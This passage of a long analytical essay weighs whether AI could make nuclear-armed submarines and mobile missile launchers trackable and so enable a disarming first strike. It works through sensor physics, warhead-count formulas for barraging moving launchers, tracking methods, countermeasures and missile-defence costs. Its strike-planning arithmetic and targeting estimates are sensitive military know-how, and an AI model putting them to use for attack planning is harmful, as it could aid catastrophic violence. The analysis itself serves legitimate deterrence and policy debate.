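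If the claim were true and false alarms were no problem, a drone flying at 300 km/h could sweep 3,600 square kilometres an hour, and 100 drones could cover 10 million square kilometres in little more than a day. But a more sensitive sensor also picks up more natural magnetic noise. Stefanick adds that cheap decoys with a magnetic field similar to a submarine's could easily fool the sensor. AI could subtract some of the known noise, but it could not tell a submarine from a decoy that produced the same field. The drones would also have to fly for weeks over distant seas, where the other side could see them.

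### Radar and lasers from above

A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which can spread upwards and slightly change the pattern of waves on the surface. Satellites might detect that change with synthetic aperture radar, which makes detailed images at night and through cloud. The United States and the Soviet Union worked hard on this method, and Chinese researchers are still publishing on it.

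In one Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, the radar image revealed a submerged object's wake under suitable conditions, but the chance of detection fell dramatically when the object was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are slow and deep. AI is good at finding faint patterns in images and could probably pick out some wakes that people would miss. But if the disturbance is far weaker than the ordinary motion of the waves, a more sensitive program mostly produces more false alarms. The method may work better against attack submarines, which hunt other submarines and sometimes have to move fast in shallow water.

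A satellite could probe below the surface directly by sending down a laser pulse and measuring the light that came back. Interest grew when Chinese scientists described their planned ocean research satellite, Guanlan, as a step towards a "transparent ocean" down to the thermocline, the layer where the water temperature drops sharply.

Stefanick calculates the laser power that such a satellite would need. The satellite passes over the sea at about 7,000 metres a second, so to hit an object 10 metres wide three times it has to fire roughly 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, the laser needs an output of 2 kilowatts, about a fifth of the power of a small laser weapon, which is demanding but not absurd. Anything else about 10 metres across would produce a false contact, though AI could reject some of these. Cloud is a harder problem because AI could not overcome it, and it covers the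 Taiwan Strait, for example, between half and four-fifths of the time.

### Finding one submarine and following them all

An attacker trying to disarm a rival would have to know where all the rival's missile submarines were at the same moment. Most claims about new sensors concern the much easier task of detecting one submarine once.

Stefanick illustrates the difference with an imaginary American search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of protected coastal waters. He makes the search unrealistically easy. Ten attack submarines take part, and each detects everything within 10 km. There are no false alarms, and nobody fights back. The Americans also know which fifth of the area each target is in.

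One complete sweep takes 63 days. If the targets stayed still, the searchers would then have found all five. But a moving submarine can slip into water that its hunters have already checked, so the chance of finding it by time t is roughly:

1 − e^(−t/T)

Here T is the time for one complete sweep. After about 180 days, the searchers have a 95% chance of finding a given submarine and a 77% chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10%.

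Even a modest improvement from AI could matter in this example. If better processing doubled the detection range to 20 km, the sweep time would halve, and the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10% to about 45%. That would worry any government, even though the result holds only if nobody defends the area. But American submarines patrol areas of open ocean that are at least ten times larger, so a search with the same forces would take years.

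Searchers who find a submarine then have to keep track of it. A submarine moving at 9 km/h could be anywhere within about 250 square kilometres an hour after the last contact, and within nearly 150,000 square kilometres after a day. If a satellite detected a submarine once a day, the searchers would have to start almost from scratch each time.

Tracking software joins separate contacts into a likely path. False alarms produce false paths, which look the same as real ones. Stefanick reports that once false alarms become too dense, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. More capable AI would bring tracking closer to this limit, but passing it would require better sensors, more sensors, or more frequent observations.

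### The debate over transparent oceans

In 2020 a group at the Australian National University asked whether science would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, when the next generation of missile submarines would be in service, and judged that it probably would. They considered broad areas of research instead of particular devices, to allow for discoveries that nobody could yet describe. That is sensible over 30 years, but it makes their forecast hard to test, because they did not have to show that any particular sensor would work.

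Others expect the change sooner. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, as AI moves from helping with detection to coordinating it. *The Standstill Conundrum*, published by a Stanford research centre, warns that new sensors and data analysis may leave states unable to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear first strike. The Guardian surveyed reported breakthroughs, most of them Chinese, and cautioned that much of the reporting is speculative.

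China is building a large sensor network. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a programme with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, which would extend across the western Pacific. They regard an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025 as an early demonstration, because Chinese and Russian forces shared information in real time on sea conditions and the movements of ships and aircraft. The exercise showed that the two navies could pool their data, but it provided much less evidence about whether they could find an American missile submarine in the open Pacific.

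The network may also have a defensive purpose. Stefanick describes a 2017 Chinese plan to spend about $300 million over five years on undersea surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Sensors there would help China protect its own missile submarines against American attack submarines. They would not directly threaten American missile submarines, which can stay thousands of kilometres away and still reach their targets.

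Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), published in *International Security*, makes the most detailed recent case against transparency. Sanchez examined the technologies that the other side of the debate mentions most often: quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space, advanced acoustic sensors and lasers. He used order-of-magnitude calculations, which test whether a method comes within roughly a factor of ten of the performance it would need.

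Most of the technologies failed for one of two reasons, which Sanchez set out in an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Lasers and space-based sensors would need technical advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future. Only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real improvement, and results in the unclassified literature suggested that it was evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Sanchez concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

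His method works well for sensors. If he estimates that a laser falls short by a factor of 1,000, a more careful calculation will not close the gap. His conclusion about AI is less certain because it depends on what unclassified algorithms have achieved so far. Navies do not publish their best results, and AI is improving quickly. Still, a secret algorithm would have to work with the same ocean noise, and an improvement of a few decibels would not be enough to cover an ocean.

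Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a report by Jones and David Victor, similarly concludes that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, the report argues that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks that connect many devices to find and attack targets. Jones and Victor expect stealth to matter more than connectivity. Stefanick is also a fellow at Brookings and thanks Jones for ideas in his paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

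None of this work can rule out a new discovery in physics. AI might speed up such research, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, and this seems a more serious danger to submarines than better sonar software. Even after such a discovery, a navy would have to build new sensors, spread them over an ocean and keep them working. Stefanick argues that a rival would have warning of such a large system and could prepare decoys and jamming against it.

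### Whose submarines are most exposed?

According to the Belfer Center's summary of Sanchez's article, these technologies pose no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that are survivable today. That claim does not cover forces that are already easier to find.

American submarines are the safest. Stefanick thinks they are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and they can disappear into the Atlantic or the Pacific without an escort. He considers them essentially invulnerable at sea, now and probably for at least the next 20 years.

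British and French submarines are also very quiet, and in 2009 one of each collided in the Atlantic. Their weakness is that there are few of them. With only one British submarine at sea, a rival would need to find and follow just that one. Under the easy conditions of Stefanick's example, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of finding a particular submarine within 60 days and about a 10% chance of finding all five.

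Russia keeps most of its missile submarines in protected seas near home, called bastions. Ships, aircraft and minefields can make these waters dangerous for American attack submarines, and Russia is developing an uncrewed vehicle that imitates a submarine. Its newer submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones. But the bases are easy to watch, and since Finland joined NATO, some have been within 200 km of the alliance's territory. Russian submarines that enter the Atlantic also face growing surveillance. The United Kingdom is spending £90 million on uncrewed systems, sensors and AI to track them (Schuler 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*).

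China's submarines are probably the most exposed of the three largest fleets. China has only six, and to reach the open Pacific they have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. They have also been noisier than the others, and a Chinese source from the early 2000s put the current type at 120 dB. If that figure is comparable with the 110 dB in the sonar example, the detection range would be about 3 km instead of 1 km. China has since improved the design, and Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calls its current undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Even in 2018, a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not be confident of finding these submarines once a crisis had begun.

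British submarines are much harder to find than Chinese ones, but the United Kingdom could lose more if its submarines became trackable. It relies on them entirely for its nuclear deterrent, whereas China could fall back on its land-based missiles.

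## Could AI make mobile land-based missiles trackable?

China's land-based missiles can make up for its weak submarines only if an attacker cannot find too many of the missiles. Mobile launchers are in some ways easier to find than submarines, because they are as big as a large truck and trailer, they drive on roads, and radar can detect them from space. AI can also help more with finding launchers, because much of the difficulty is sorting through images and signals quickly. But AI cannot reveal a launcher inside a tunnel or make an attacker's missile fly faster. Small countries such as North Korea have the most to fear. Russia and China can probably keep many of their launchers hidden, but only if they work at it constantly.

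### From sighting to strike

An attacker has to complete five steps:

1. Watch the area where the launchers operate.
2. Recognise a launcher among other vehicles.
3. Keep track of it as it moves.
4. Pass its location to a weapon.
5. Strike before it has moved too far.

AI helps most with recognising and tracking launchers, and it can shorten the delay in passing on their location. Watching the area depends mainly on having enough satellites or aircraft, and the strike's success depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive.

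In peacetime an attacker could skip most of these steps. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, where a surprise attack could destroy them as easily as silos. Tracking matters once the launchers have left their garrisons, either because a crisis has begun or because the government no longer thinks the garrisons are safe and keeps the launchers on patrol.

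### How far a launcher can get

Suppose that a launcher travels at 60 km/h and a warhead lands 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could by then be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys every launcher within 3 km, the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover the area. If the delay is only 10 minutes, about 11 are enough. The number of warheads is roughly:

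n = (vt / r)²

Here v is the launcher's speed, t is the delay and r is the distance at which a warhead destroys a launcher. Halving the delay cuts the number of warheads needed by three-quarters.

A blast radius of 3 km is realistic. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, uses 2.875 km for a 100-kiloton warhead, taken from a 2001 study of American nuclear war plans. Blast radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, so the 455-kiloton warheads on some American submarine missiles would reach nearly 5 km. The 10-minute case would take about four of these larger warheads, close to the three in the RAND model that Geist and Lohn described. Blast circles also have to overlap to leave no gaps, and Li's allowance for this would raise the number of smaller warheads from 100 to nearly 160.

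A heavy launcher cannot drive across country in every direction, and its reliance on roads makes the attacker's task easier. When Li wrote, China had about 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre. The table applies that figure to the same example and ignores overlap.

| Delay | Warheads to cover the whole area | To cover roads at China's average density | To cover a single road |
|---|---|---|---|
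| 30 minutes | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 44 | 36 | 7 |
| 14 minutes | 22 | 17 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 11 | 9 | 3 |

Mountains can help either the attacker or the defender. They slow a launcher down and may leave it with only one road to use. China's speed limit on its lowest grade of road is 20 km/h in hilly country, and at that speed a launcher travels as far in 30 minutes as it would in 10 minutes at 60 km/h. But mountains also block radar and are good places for tunnels. Even a reinforced garage could help the defender. If it cut the radius within which a warhead destroys the launcher from 3 km to 1 km, the attacker would need nine times as many warheads.

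The table also suggests how much AI could help the attacker. According to Li, a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 km away takes about 14 minutes to arrive. If the attacker needs another 16 minutes to check the image, choose the target and give the order, AI that did all this instantly would reduce the number of warheads needed from 100 to 22. To get below 22, the attacker would need weapons that were closer, faster or able to change course in flight. A conventional weapon would have to land almost on top of the launcher, so it would need updated information until the last moment unless the launcher had stopped.

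Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect the 20 or so launchers he expected China to have. If the United States knew where they all were when it fired, it would have enough warheads to bombard the roads around each one. Destroying a launcher moving at 40 km/h would take 8 to 16 warheads. At that rate, destroying China's present 132 launchers would take about 1,050 to 2,100 warheads, and the United States has 1,895 for its submarines.

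### Recognising a launcher

Satellites can search with cameras, which need daylight and clear skies, or with radar. Synthetic aperture radar works best on stationary objects. Another radar mode, moving target indication, detects moving vehicles because their motion slightly changes the frequency of the echo, as the pitch of a siren changes when an ambulance passes.

The radar then has to distinguish launchers from ordinary trucks. If a country has 100 launchers and a million heavy trucks, software that mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers would produce 10,000 false alarms. Combining two sensors that each make errors 1% of the time would cut this to about 100, or one for every real launcher, as long as the sensors' errors are independent. AI is well suited to this task because it can compare radar, photographs and radio signals far faster than human analysts can.

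*AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) summarises the argument of Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, who doubted that AI could make mobile missiles trackable. They objected that few images of launchers are available to train a recognition system, and that a machine cannot work out for itself what distinguishes a launcher. Kallenborn replied that spies and drones can collect more images and that people can check the results. The objection is weaker now than in 2019, because newer image-recognition systems need fewer examples and can learn from computer-generated pictures. These systems still have trouble recognising a launcher disguised as a truck.

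### Keeping track

An attacker that has recognised a launcher can still lose it in traffic. Li examined a planned American network of 21 radar satellites and found many ways this could happen. Three-storey buildings close to the road would block the radar until the satellite was 51 degrees above the horizon, and the radar could not pick out moving vehicles from above 70 degrees. It could therefore detect the launcher only between those angles, and its chance of doing so would be less than one in four. With trees on both sides of the road, it would have almost no chance.

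The radar also loses any vehicle that is moving neither towards it nor away from it. This happens for a moment at almost every turn, and on a straight road it could last up to 100 seconds. If the signal returns at a busy junction, the operators may not know which vehicle is the launcher.

AI could improve the guess about which vehicle is the launcher. If software picks the right vehicle at each busy junction 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of still following the launcher after 20 junctions. At 99%, the chance is 82%. The software might also learn where launchers usually go. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the American think tank FPRI, Yale political scientist Paul Bracken argued that such analysis could predict a launcher's next two locations. It could also separate routine movements from unusual ones, for example by checking whether senior commanders were present.

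Bracken expects progress to come from combining many sources, including hacked phones and security cameras, drone video, spies and new kinds of radar, and does not expect any single sensor to be enough. Cold War satellites passed over only occasionally, but these sources could observe the same target repeatedly without its owner noticing.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) now writes that AI combined with other technologies can track moving targets that nobody could track reliably until quite recently. He compares the method with American car insurers' phone apps, which learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison explains the method well but is little guide to how well it works against an army. Drivers choose to install the app in return for a discount, whereas launcher crews can leave their phones behind. Launchers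 that spend most of their time in garrison also give the software few journeys to learn from.

In an Inside Science article, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on Asian nuclear forces, asked whether anyone could reliably combine so much satellite data and deliver it in time to act. Such doubts are much less convincing now because AI is very good at this kind of work, though it helps much less when no sensor has a view of the launcher.

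### Satellites that follow moving vehicles

The United States has wanted to track vehicles from space for decades. Li describes Discoverer II, a programme begun in 1998 that was to have 24 satellites. Congress ended it two years later because of doubts about its cost and schedule. The plan for 21 satellites came next.

Much larger networks are now in orbit. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has hundreds in low orbit, and it confirmed in May 2026 that they help to track moving targets on the ground (Machi, *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission*). How well they do this is secret. Breaking Defense reported in August 2025 that the first satellites dedicated to the task would not launch until 2028, and that earlier ones could help but had mainly been built for other work.

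Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) reports that the US Space Force asked for $1.02 billion to buy ground-tracking satellites in 2027, up from the $154 million Congress approved for the previous year. It asked for another $1.06 billion to develop moving-target satellites. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reported that the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space.

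An NRO official told Defense Daily (*Space GMTI Evolution Of U.S. Satellite Proliferation, NRO Official Says*) that the size of the network will depend on how often it has to observe each target. Pimpale estimates that radar satellites pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. A launcher moving at 60 km/h could drive 30 km between passes, so each new search would have to cover about 2,800 square kilometres. A network with no gaps in coverage would remove that problem, and Pimpale thinks a country could build one today without AI.

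Less is known about China's satellites. Bracken wrote in 2020 that China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft, which makes sense because the United States keeps its land-based missiles in silos. Pimpale believes that China is also working towards continuous radar coverage, on a similar schedule to the United States. The United States takes the Chinese satellites seriously enough to want ways of disabling them. In July 2026, the nominee to lead the Space Force named this as a top priority, alongside the American tracking satellites (Wolfe, 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*).

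### North Korea is not China

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. To show how much sensors have improved since then, Lieber and Press modelled how much of North Korea's road network newer sensors could cover. They concluded that the country's launchers were vulnerable to detection and attack.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls Lieber and Press's analysis impressive but thinks it could lead readers to overestimate how exposed launchers are in general. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times the area of North Korea, and aircraft flying outside its borders cannot see into most of it. The model also covers only the first of the attacker's five steps, by showing which roads sensors could cover. A launcher on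 a visible road may still look like a truck, and other launchers may stay in tunnels until their crews are ready to fire.

Thomas MacDonald has made the most thorough case that launchers in large countries can survive. *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated networks of radar satellites and the attacks they would make possible. It found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. At the rate the Space Force requested for 2027, the United States would need almost a century to spend $200 billion. That comparison leaves out the NRO's secret budget. Mass production may also have made satellites much cheaper than MacDonald assumed, so his finding about countermeasures is more likely to hold up than his finding about cost.

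In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars underestimate launchers because they tacitly assume that crews will operate them badly. In MacDonald's view, simple changes in operating habits would be enough to protect launchers today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Pimpale agrees that a defender could put good countermeasures in place within months, but he worries about the months before that, especially if the attacker built its tracking system in secret. Complete surprise seems unlikely, though, since the United States has discussed its plans in public since 1998.

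China's mobile launchers matter more than most countries' because its other nuclear forces are weaker. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that China's submarines are probably not survivable and that its bombers are too few and too old-fashioned to make up for them. But China has long lived with doubts about whether its forces would survive an attack. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. Wu infers that China needs very little certainty to feel that its deterrent works. If that is still true, gradual progress in American tracking may alarm Chinese leaders less than American theorists expect.

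### How to hide a launcher

The simplest way for a launcher to hide from satellites is to stay under cover while they pass. If they pass every 30 minutes, a launcher that drives at 60 km/h needs a shelter every 30 km or less. If they pass every five minutes, it needs one every 5 km, or 60 shelters along 300 km of road instead of 10. Once satellite coverage is continuous, the launcher has to stay under cover for the whole journey.

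Cover that works against one sensor may fail against another. In 2020, 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* showed that a commercial radar satellite had detected a North Korean submarine under an awning that hid it from cameras. Metal mesh stops radar but not light. Pimpale suggests roofing over a few hundred miles of remote government road with both mesh and opaque fabric.

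An attacker could respond by using satellite lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the fabric, but the instruments would have to be much more sensitive than today's. The defender could then seal the tunnels and filter the exhaust, or run the launchers on electricity. Pimpale notes that the result would resemble the costly shelter networks the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. The launchers might survive, but they would be expensive and limited in which roads they could use.

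Deep tunnels offer better protection, but their entrances are hard to hide. KETR's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018) describes a base about 135 km from Seoul with tunnels built to house truck-mounted missiles. Researchers found the base in commercial satellite images, but an attacker would also have to know whether the launchers were inside.

A defender can also weaken the radar echo. Li calculated that a flat-sided cover could reduce a launcher's echo to a fiftieth of its normal strength, and that a network would then need 200 satellites instead of 21 for the same coverage. At the theoretical limit, a thousandth of the normal echo, it would need more than 2,100. A network of 200 satellites looked far too expensive in 2007. The NRO now has hundreds of satellites, but how many carry suitable radar is secret.

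Jamming hides the radar echo in radio noise, but it also reveals where the jammer is, so the defender has to jam places without launchers too. Destroying a few satellites would have crippled a network of 21 but would do little to one of several hundred. A defender could try to blind only the satellites passing overhead, though in peacetime this might look like the start of a war.

Decoys counter AI's main advantage, which is combining data from different sensors. This removes false alarms only when the sensors make different mistakes, and a good decoy fools several at once. It needs the right shape, heat and radar echo, and it has to move like a real launcher, which takes trained crews. AI could help plan convincing movements and fake the radio traffic that goes with them.

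The defender can also attack the recognition software. Specially designed patterns can make a program mistake one object for another, but they work best when the designer knows the program, and a pattern that fools a camera may not fool radar. Kallenborn suggests corrupting the data a rival's system learns from, for instance by changing the labels on its images. That would require access to secret files, but the rival might not discover the damage until it tried to use the system.

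### When hiding causes a crisis

Most of these countermeasures work only if the launchers are out of their garrisons, and sending them out is dangerous. Bracken calls a full dispersal of mobile missiles an extraordinary step that no country has taken. A government might do it only to protect its missiles or show resolve, but a rival could read it as preparation for an attack. If the rival could also track the launchers, it might be tempted to strike while it still knew where they were. Bracken thinks smaller nuclear powers such as Pakistan and North Korea have not understood this danger.

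Bracken considers a larger arsenal the most likely response to better tracking. In 2019, the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would double its nuclear forces within a decade, and he suggested that fear of AI-guided searches might be part of the reason. China's stockpile has since roughly doubled, but American missile defences gave China another reason to expand it.

Li thought China could safely move its missiles around without warheads as long as it believed it could hide them. He worried that, even without a breakthrough in tracking, American claims could convince Chinese leaders that the satellites could follow every launcher. They might then keep warheads on the missiles even in peacetime, which would make an accident or a theft much more dangerous.

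## Would an AI lead add up to a disarming strike, or would countermeasures keep pace?

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy them all at almost the same moment, along with the silos and bombers, and stop any weapons it missed. A lead in AI is unlikely to make this possible against Russia or China as long as they keep adapting, and much of that adapting needs little AI. States with small nuclear forces are in more danger. So are states that notice the threat too late, because while some countermeasures take weeks, a new class of submarine takes a decade or more.

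### Six tasks at the same time

Pimpale lists what an attacker must achieve together:

1. Arrive too fast for launch on warning, or disable it.
2. Find and destroy the submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

According to Pimpale's longer essay, the attacker's best chance is a surprise attack in peacetime, when only the few submarines at sea are hidden. The attacker would have to find those submarines and hit everything else before the victim could launch. A submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path can cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. Pimpale thinks the victim's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch.

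Striking before leaders can respond may not prevent retaliation, however. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gave two examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack wiped out the national command. An attacker that disarmed the United States might also still face the submarines of its allies, Britain and France.

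Pimpale argues that greater accuracy could weaken the nuclear taboo's restraint on a disarming strike, because smaller warheads would kill fewer people. He cites a 1986 study of an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads, which estimated that the blasts would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people and the fallout 2.2 to 14.9 million. If AI improved guidance enough that half the warheads landed within 10 to 15 metres of their targets, a 0.3-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo, and the whole strike might kill tens of thousands of people.

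But such small warheads are useful only against targets that stay still. The blast of a 0.3-kiloton warhead reaches about a seventh as far as that of a 100-kiloton one, so an attacker bombarding the area around a moving launcher would need nearly 50 times as many warheads. The low-casualty version of the strike therefore depends on hitting the launchers while they are in their garrisons.

### Why 95% is not enough

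If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all ten, the attacker needs a 99.5% chance against each one. The table also includes China's 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 132 launchers | Average number of launchers left |
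|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.1% | 6.6 |
| 99% | 90% | 27% | 1.3 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 88% | 0.1 |

An attacker can reduce the risk from independent failures by using more weapons. If each shot has a 95% chance of destroying its target, firing two independent shots at each submarine would raise the chance of destroying all ten to about 98%.

In practice, failures often share a cause. Suppose the attacker's tracking works perfectly unless the defender has a decoy the attacker doesn't know about, and there is a 5% chance that it does. The chance of destroying any one submarine is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all ten is also 95%, up from 60% when failures are independent. However, a failed attack now leaves all ten submarines instead of the usual one or two, and second shots don't help because the same decoy misleads them too.

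The six tasks are linked in a similar way. Complete surprise would make almost all of them easier, because the launchers would be in their garrisons and the bombers on the ground. A single mistake, such as a torpedo hitting the first submarine 20 minutes early, could make almost all of them harder by giving the crews of the other weapons time to respond. The plan's odds therefore depend mostly on a few shared assumptions, such as that no one has leaked it.

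The attacker might also settle for destroying most, but not all, of the other side's weapons. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A lagging state cannot be sure which view its rival's leaders will take in a crisis, so it might start to worry long before the rival could destroy all its weapons.

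### Shooting down the survivors

The attacker's missile defences determine how many weapons a disarming strike can miss. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. If one submarine survived and launched 40 warheads, about as many as a British submarine carries, roughly 17 would get through even if every interceptor were within reach.

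In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that a Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, of which about 76 would get through. These estimates rest on assumptions that favour the defence. They also point out that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades but has never demonstrated that it could intercept even one warhead under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

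With interceptors of this quality, the leading state would have to fire ten at each of the 100 warheads to have a 95% chance of stopping them all. Pimpale puts today's price at $70 million per interceptor, so the 1,000 needed would cost $70 billion. He expects AI to cut the price to about $3 million each, which would reduce the total to about $3 billion. But if each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the state would need 10,000 interceptors, costing $700 billion at today's price or about $30 billion at the price Pimpale expects.

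Pimpale proposes countering decoys with a laser that vaporises a thin layer of each object's surface. The recoil pushes a light decoy off course but barely moves a heavy warhead. Nobody has built such a system. Winter-Levy also expects rivals to disguise their missile tests so that AI learns to misidentify decoys.

A defence could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. Golden Dome, the layered missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would try to do this with space-based interceptors, its most contentious part. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram missiles during this stage of flight.

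Because satellites circle the Earth, only a few are in the right place when a missile takes off. Pimpale assumes that the United States would need 10,000 satellites in orbit to be sure of stopping one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten launched from the same place. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the figure at more than 1,600 for one North Korean missile and many times that for a modern missile with faster engines. A submarine can fire about one missile a minute, which makes it the hardest launcher to defend against.

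Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half for launch and half for construction. That assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram and $100,000 for each interceptor. With his figures for today's launch prices and for the price of the interceptors planned in the 1980s, the total would be $250–310 billion. Albon (2025) reports in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* that the interceptors are the main expense, so the assumed interceptor price matters more than the assumed launch price. Satellites in low orbits also need regular replacement, which Pimpale's estimate leaves out.

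Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, is far from making a disarming strike possible. Its constellation of orbiting interceptors does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, Scientific American, September 2026). The Pentagon expects the programme to cost $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office expects $1.2 trillion, according to *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). Lamb and Grego report that those running the programme will concentrate first on protecting the country's leadership and on stopping attacks from emerging missile powers such as North Korea.

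Lamb and Grego see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Pimpale agrees that stopping an intact arsenal is probably implausible. His claim is about stopping the few dozen missiles left after a first strike, which Lamb and Grego call a "ragged retaliation". Lamb and Grego are pessimistic about that too, and expect the present ground-based system to cope with only a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures for the next 15 years. Their forecast does not account for AI making interceptors 20 times cheaper, so the disagreement is largely about cost.

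### Could AI make the attack affordable?

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, the lagging state builds a missile for $1 million and the leading state needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The ratio is 10, so the leading state would lose a spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the leading state can outbuild its rival.

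The example assumes one interceptor for each missile. If the missile carries six warheads and each warhead takes ten interceptors, the leading state needs 60, and the ratio is 6 even at the lower price. But if a first strike destroys 19 of every 20 missiles, only one in 20 is left to intercept, and the ratio falls to 0.3, leaving aside the cost of the strike. This is the best argument for Pimpale's position, because moderate success at one task makes the next much cheaper. However, the argument relies on an average. If the surviving missiles are all on the same submarine, the leading state needs enough interceptors for every missile on board.

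Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. He looked at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development made up 28–48% of spending, sales and administration 21–22%, and the cost of producing what they sold 31–51%.

These figures support a smaller saving than he predicts. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, and production costs stayed the same, total spending would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by 68–80%. Pimpale has some reasons to expect this. Production costs include many engineers' salaries, and a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he also admits that making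 hundreds of thousands of interceptors depends on factory know-how that AI may not be able to supply.

Progress in 2026 has made some of Pimpale's assumptions about AI out of date. He wrote that models could do one-hour software tasks with 80% reliability and would manage multi-day tasks by the early 2030s. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also wrote that AI lacked creativity in research, but it has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The design work could therefore be ready years earlier than he expected.

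AI would speed up design much more than the physical work. If each interceptor weighs a tonne, as Pimpale assumes, putting 100,000 into orbit would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes. Pimpale allows three to five years for building a missile defence, and factories and launches account for most of that time. Better AI might let construction start sooner, but the rival could still watch it happen.

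### The case that the strike would stay too uncertain

Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Even an extremely capable AI would have to estimate the chance of success from simulations, and the attacker could not tell whether they were accurate or badly misleading.

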